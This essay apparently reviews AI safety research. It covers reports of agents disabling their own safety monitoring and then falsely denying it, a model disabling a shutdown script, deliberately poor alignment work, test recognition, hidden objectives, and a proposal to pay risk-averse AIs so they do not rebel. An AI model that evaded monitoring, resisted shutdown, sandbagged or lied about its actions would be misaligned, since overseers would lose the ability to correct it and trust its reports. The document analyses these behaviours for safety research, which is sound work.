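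OpenAI publishes short reports on cases in which its agents misbehaved. In October 2026 it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

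A report like this establishes that an agent can behave this way in real use, which no staged test can fully prove, but not how often it happens or why. The agent may have made the false denial because it wanted to hide its actions, had lost track of them, or had misunderstood the question. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to replay the case with the agent's record of its actions restored, or check its activations when it gave the denial.

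Counting cases doesn't give a rate either. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out a set that turned out to contain a fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others of similar severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because few of those transcripts would have involved a model in a position to attack anyone. A more useful figure would be how often models attacked in runs where they had both a tempting target and a way to reach it, which is closer to what AISI measured in July.

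### Outside checks

The public mostly learns about these cases from the companies whose models misbehaved, which decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Outsiders can follow this argument but can't check most of the evidence for it. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

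AISI's investigation is one of the better checks so far. AISI had the transcripts from the start because the incident happened on its own systems, and it could see the models' full reasoning. But it worked closely with Anthropic and had no details of how the models were trained. AISI also depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

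METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing these incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. This partly addresses the problem of selective disclosure, since METR can look for cases that Anthropic didn't describe.

METR has already checked Anthropic's claims on a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. After seeing internal data, METR said in November 2026 that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. This shows an outside reviewer with good access can reach a less favourable conclusion than the developer. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's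 is an improvement, but readers still can't verify the conclusion themselves.

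## How targeted work fits within general alignment research

An AI with unintended spite is misaligned, so work to reduce that spite is alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) proposes using adversarial training and interpretability against conflict-seeking preferences, and acknowledges that this "just is alignment research" directed at one type of behaviour. If all work on conflict were like this, there would be little reason to treat it as a separate subject.

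### Is alignment enough to prevent conflict?

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. Call the probability that developers achieve this $p$. Research on conflict then lowers the risk of a conflict that the overseers don't want by

$$R = p\,R_{\text{aligned}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{misaligned}},$$

where $R_{\text{aligned}}$ is what the research achieves if alignment succeeds and $R_{\text{misaligned}}$ is what it achieves if alignment fails. If alignment is sufficient to prevent unwanted conflict, $R_{\text{aligned}}$ is zero, because there is nothing left to prevent. If alignment is necessary, in the sense that nothing else helps without it, $R_{\text{misaligned}}$ is zero. If both are true, anyone worried about conflict should simply work on raising $p$. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that neither is.

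In its argument against sufficiency, a conflict is *unendorsed* if the AI's overseer, at the time of deployment, would not have endorsed it on reflection. A war that an AI later talked its overseer into could therefore still be unendorsed. The argument also relies on Hubinger's distinction between an AI's intentions and its competence at carrying them out once deployed. An AI with good intentions can still start an unendorsed conflict if it makes a mistake about cooperation and if consulting its overseer doesn't prevent the conflict.

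The mistake may come from a lack of skill. The AI might be unable to prove its intentions or make a binding promise, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* suggests that there may be fundamental computational obstacles to doing either. Or the AI may misread what its overseer wants. The freight agent might know how much its company dislikes lawsuits, but not whether the company wants it to commit to a threat before hearing the rival's offer.

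Consultation could fail because an auction closes in ten seconds, or because the managers have relied on the agent's advice for so long that they no longer judge it independently. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 1 negotiation in 100 and the managers catch 90% of these mistakes, 1 negotiation in 1,000 still ends in a fight that nobody on the company's side wanted. A freight company could tolerate that rate, but the argument concerns AGIs that might start a war.

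This is a reasonable case for studying conflict, but it gives little reason to work on spite, because an AI that is trying to do what its overseers want isn't acting on unwanted spite. It mainly supports the Center's proposal for a manual telling overseers how to keep their AIs from making bad commitments early on. The manual might rule out some kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. The Center suggests that research on detecting conflict-seeking preferences would help here too, by showing which failures of cooperation are common in AIs. That benefit is indirect, so the case for targeting spite depends mostly on what it could achieve if alignment fails.

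### The two SmartVaults

The Center thinks developers might be able to shape one preference of an AI even if they can't otherwise control its goals, because they may be able to predict whether training favours conflict without predicting which goals the AI will end up with.

Its example extends one from a report on getting AIs to reveal what they know. A SmartVault is an AI that guards a diamond and reports to human overseers, who can't always tell whether its reports are true. Now suppose that developers train two of them in a shared environment and repeatedly select whichever gets the higher reward. As with the bidding agents selected on relative scores, this favours a system that acts as if it were maximising

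$$r_1 - c\,r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, $r_2$ is the other's, and $c$ is above zero. What the system learns to value may be something that merely went along with reward in training, such as one of the following.

| What SmartVault1 wants for itself | What competition may add |
|---|---|
| Its diamond stays in the vault | SmartVault2 loses its diamond |
| Its camera shows a diamond | SmartVault2's camera shows an empty vault |
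| Its overseer is pleased | SmartVault2's overseer is displeased |

Only the first row resembles what the developers wanted. Competition pushes towards the right-hand column in every row, so the developers can foresee that push without knowing which row they will get. They can remove it by no longer rewarding the systems competitively, even if they still can't make either system tell the truth. The Center compares this to human evolution. An observer might not have predicted what particular things people would come to care about, but could have predicted from the competition between them that people would sometimes want to harm each other.

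The Center partly agrees with the objection that nobody can steer a misaligned AI's goals. It thinks it would be difficult to steer such an AI's conduct in a conflict in any particular direction. It has more hope for coarse changes, such as making the AI less inclined towards conflict, than for fine ones, such as making it reason more cautiously about commitments. Even a coarse change has to be made before the AI starts behaving well just to get through training, so the argument depends on whether training is path-dependent, which is unresolved.

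It also requires the AI to come to value the harm for its own sake, and to value harming more than one rival. An AI that only wanted SmartVault2's camera to fail would do little damage once SmartVault2 was gone. The Center thinks a general form of spite is more likely if an AI trains in several competitive environments, because "find out what my counterpart wants and prevent it" is simpler than a separate grudge against each counterpart. This is plausible, but no experiment in this area has tested it on a language model.

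Even an AI trained alone meets "virtual" agents during training, and these encounters could favour helping or harming others. The Center therefore suggests rewarding helpful conduct towards others early in training, in the hope that some of it lasts. The case for trying this rests more on the few resources it would need than on confidence that it would work.

### Could AI assistants do the work later?

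One objection to doing this research now is that, if alignment succeeds, capable AI assistants could probably do it much faster than people can today. The objection is stronger than it was in 2022, since AI is already speeding up research at the companies that build it. The Center accepts much of the objection and recommends prioritizing the question of how overseers should use such assistants and postponing questions that can wait.

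Some targeted work can't wait for AI assistants to do it, because an AI might lock in a bad commitment or become incorrigibly misaligned before they can contribute much. The assistants' work may also be hard to trust. Forethought points out that misaligned AIs would have reason to do deliberately poor work on alignment, where it is hard to tell which plans are sound. A developer who asked a possibly spiteful AI to design a test for spite would need some other way to check the test.

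The Center concludes that general alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, but that work specifically on conflict deserves some of the effort.

### Fixing faults one at a time

A common worry about narrow targets is that developers will correct individual faults without removing their cause. The model in Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit had 52 odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, that came from its aim of scoring highly. Training it to leave out the chocolate would not have removed the other 51 habits or the aim behind them.

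Researchers who aim at alignment in general may have no way to tell whether their work is succeeding, as one of Google DeepMind's interpretability teams argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team starts from a goal that matters for advanced AI, such as detecting deception in future systems. It then picks a *proxy task* that researchers can attempt now, such as catching a current model that lies about having faked its tests. A proxy task is worth using only if success would make researchers believe they had come closer to the real goal.

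As an example of how this can go wrong, the post describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of them but miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that much of the field had become "marginalist" and no longer hoped to solve misalignment. The critic mainly meant other work, but called pragmatic interpretability a step in the same direction. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk without "solving" anything. They disagree partly about how hard the problem is. Narrow work is a good use of effort if a series of partial defences can make advanced AI reasonably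 safe, but if safety requires a new theory of intelligence, it may use up time needed to find one.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If that is right, developers could fix every fault they can find today and still learn little about the hard part of alignment.

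There is a way to make narrow work more informative, which is to check whether correcting some faults also corrects related ones. With the hidden-objectives model, researchers could train away 30 of the habits and measure the other 22. If those disappeared too, the training would probably have reached the shared aim. If they stayed, it would have taught the model 30 exceptions. (The researchers would also have to rule out that the model had merely learned to recognise the test.)

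### Interpretability teams change their priorities

Interpretability researchers have had the same argument. The long-standing aim of *mechanistic interpretability* is to reverse-engineer a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they interact to produce behaviour. Google DeepMind's team dropped this as its main goal because it was disappointed by the progress, and because newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly.

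Sparse autoencoders were part of the disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and often measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. It later concluded that it could learn little from this measure about what they were good for. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected probes built on an autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody was looking for, but prefers simpler methods when it has a specific question.

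Its leading example of such a question is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and test recognition. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. Steering it against recognising tests raised the rate to about 8%. The most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. But several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the misbehaviour. This makes the 8% harder to interpret, because researchers who tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour might have found a vector that causes it rather than revealing it.

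Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require examining the model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a list of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Someone who had assumed a drive for self-preservation might have spent months training against the wrong problem.

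Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change for somewhat different reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's new focus on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main subjects include misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey stresses the need for this work, whereas Google DeepMind's team stressed what the older programme had failed to deliver. Incidents such as the one at AISI need investigating, and black-box monitoring may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team still does basic research, and is also studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

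There is still a case for trying to understand networks fully. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares doing without a deep theory of neural networks to doing epidemiology without genetics, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques in the end. A complete account of a network could also reveal faults that nobody had thought to build a probe for. But producing one may not be possible, and Google DeepMind's team lists serious obstacles. For example, autoencoders still leave large errors, and networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes that part look less important than it was.

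*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a sharper criticism, that judging every method by its results against black-box alternatives will favour methods that win those comparisons, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It cites natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of a model's activations can include thoughts the model never had, and which can't show what part of the activations led to a description. The danger is real, but the post's advice to commit either to understanding or to results seems too strict. Google DeepMind's team counts correct predictions as results, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, and these predictions are also a fair test of whether researchers understand the model. The team sees ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't claim that it should stop.

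### Should spite be treated with other dark traits?

A target can also be too narrow because the fault is one of several related ones. In people, spitefulness tends to occur alongside sadism, psychopathy and other "dark" traits. Some psychologists attribute this to a common core, roughly a readiness to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense. If language models learn characters from human writing, they may learn these traits together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent decision to focus on malevolent personas, which include spitefulness, fits this view.

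Experiments on models give it some support. Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona" feature suggest that bad traits can spread together, and Wu and Shi's steering experiment suggests that Gemma represents bad motives together.

Treating the dark traits together appeals to developers mainly because it might let them reduce spite without any examples of it, by suppressing a malevolent character that is easier to bring out and measure. But this might not remove all the spite. Suppose the freight agent scores 8 for spite, of which 5 comes from the malevolent character and 3 from training that ranked it against one rival. Suppressing the character would leave the 3. The agent might then score well on every other dark trait and still accept a loss to hurt that rival, so developers would still need to test for spite separately.

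Work on malevolence would also probably miss preferences that make conflict more likely but involve no ill will. An agent that never forgives a broken promise, or that likes to gamble, may otherwise be honest and kind.

The most useful experiment would compare different origins of spite. Researchers could make one model spiteful by training it on vengeful characters and another by ranking it against a competitor, then suppress the malevolent persona in both. If both became equally unwilling to destroy a rival's money, that would be a strong case for treating dark traits as a group. If only the first improved, researchers would still need to change competitive training. So far, the evidence that traits spread together comes mostly from adding bad behaviour to models, and removing bad behaviour doesn't always work as well as adding it.

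### Risk aversion as a second line of defence

Developers might also try to set preferences other than spite in case alignment fails. Forethought's June 2026 proposal is to make AIs so risk-averse that even a misaligned one would accept payment instead of rebelling. Like the SmartVault argument, this doesn't require developers to know what the AI ultimately wants.

Forethought recommends aiming for a particular utility function over wealth $w$ in dollars,

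$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI gains. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability $s$ and leave it with nothing otherwise. Success brings almost unlimited wealth, so rebelling has an expected utility of about $s$. If it trusts people to pay a promised sum $x$ with probability $q$, it prefers to cooperate when

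$$q\,(1 - e^{-\alpha x}) > s, \quad \text{which means} \quad x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q - s}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, $s = 0.50$ and $q = 0.51$, an offer of $394 is enough. Paid as a wage, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. For a risk-neutral AI, the offer would have to be 98% of everything it could gain by rebelling. No payment is enough if $s$ is as large as $q$.

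More risk aversion isn't always better. An AI that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, and would lose its wage by doing so, would cooperate at $\alpha = 0.01$ but steal at $\alpha = 0.1$. Less risk aversion mostly makes the deal more expensive. With an $\alpha$ 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI.

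This has a clear advantage over spite as a training target. Once developers have chosen $\alpha$, they can calculate the right answer to any gamble and reward it accurately, whereas nobody has a comparable standard for how a spite-free agent should respond to a betrayal.

Current models aren't close to the level of risk aversion that Forethought has in mind. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, meaning how far below a gamble's average payout a model values it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had premiums of about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. An agent with a 15% premium would accept about $4.25 million in place of an even chance of $10 million or nothing, whereas an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would accept $69. If the utility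 function above described the agent with the 15% premium, the offer needed to prevent its rebellion would be about $64 million.

Because behaviour changes with the stakes, a test at one scale is also weak evidence about behaviour at another, and nobody can safely test the gamble that matters most. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, but acknowledges that this is still very far from a real chance of world domination. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested several ways of training risk aversion into open models. The table shows how often four models chose the best action for an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ after training on demonstrations, one of the simpler methods.

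| Model | Medium stakes | High stakes | Astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20% | 17% | 12% |

The two Gemma models performed only a little worse as the stakes rose, which is encouraging. Whether the training worked at all varied much more, and the larger Qwen model mostly failed to learn the behaviour even at medium stakes. The models were all making choices on a test, so the results can't show what a model would do with a real opportunity to take over.

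Risk aversion could have side effects. Forethought notes that some risk-averse characters in human writing are timid and regretful, and that training an AI to be risk-averse might also give it those traits. It also warns against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising human welfare. An AI with both might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out.

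Risk aversion would not make an AI less spiteful. An AI could prefer a safe wage to a rebellion and then spend the wage on hurting a rival, which is one reason to vet how AIs spend their payments, as Forethought proposes. Removing spite would not stop an AI from gambling on a rebellion for other reasons, so making AIs risk-averse and removing spite are better thought of as complements than as alternatives.

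How much either would add depends on how often it fails when alignment does. If alignment fails 20% of the time and risk aversion holds in half of those cases, the chance that both fail is 10%. But if alignment usually fails because the AI learned to fake good behaviour in training, the AI could fake risk aversion too, and the chance that both fail would stay close to 20%. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can fake anything. In one experiment it cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. This is good evidence that models learn the behaviour quickly, but not that the behaviour would survive what they learn afterwards.
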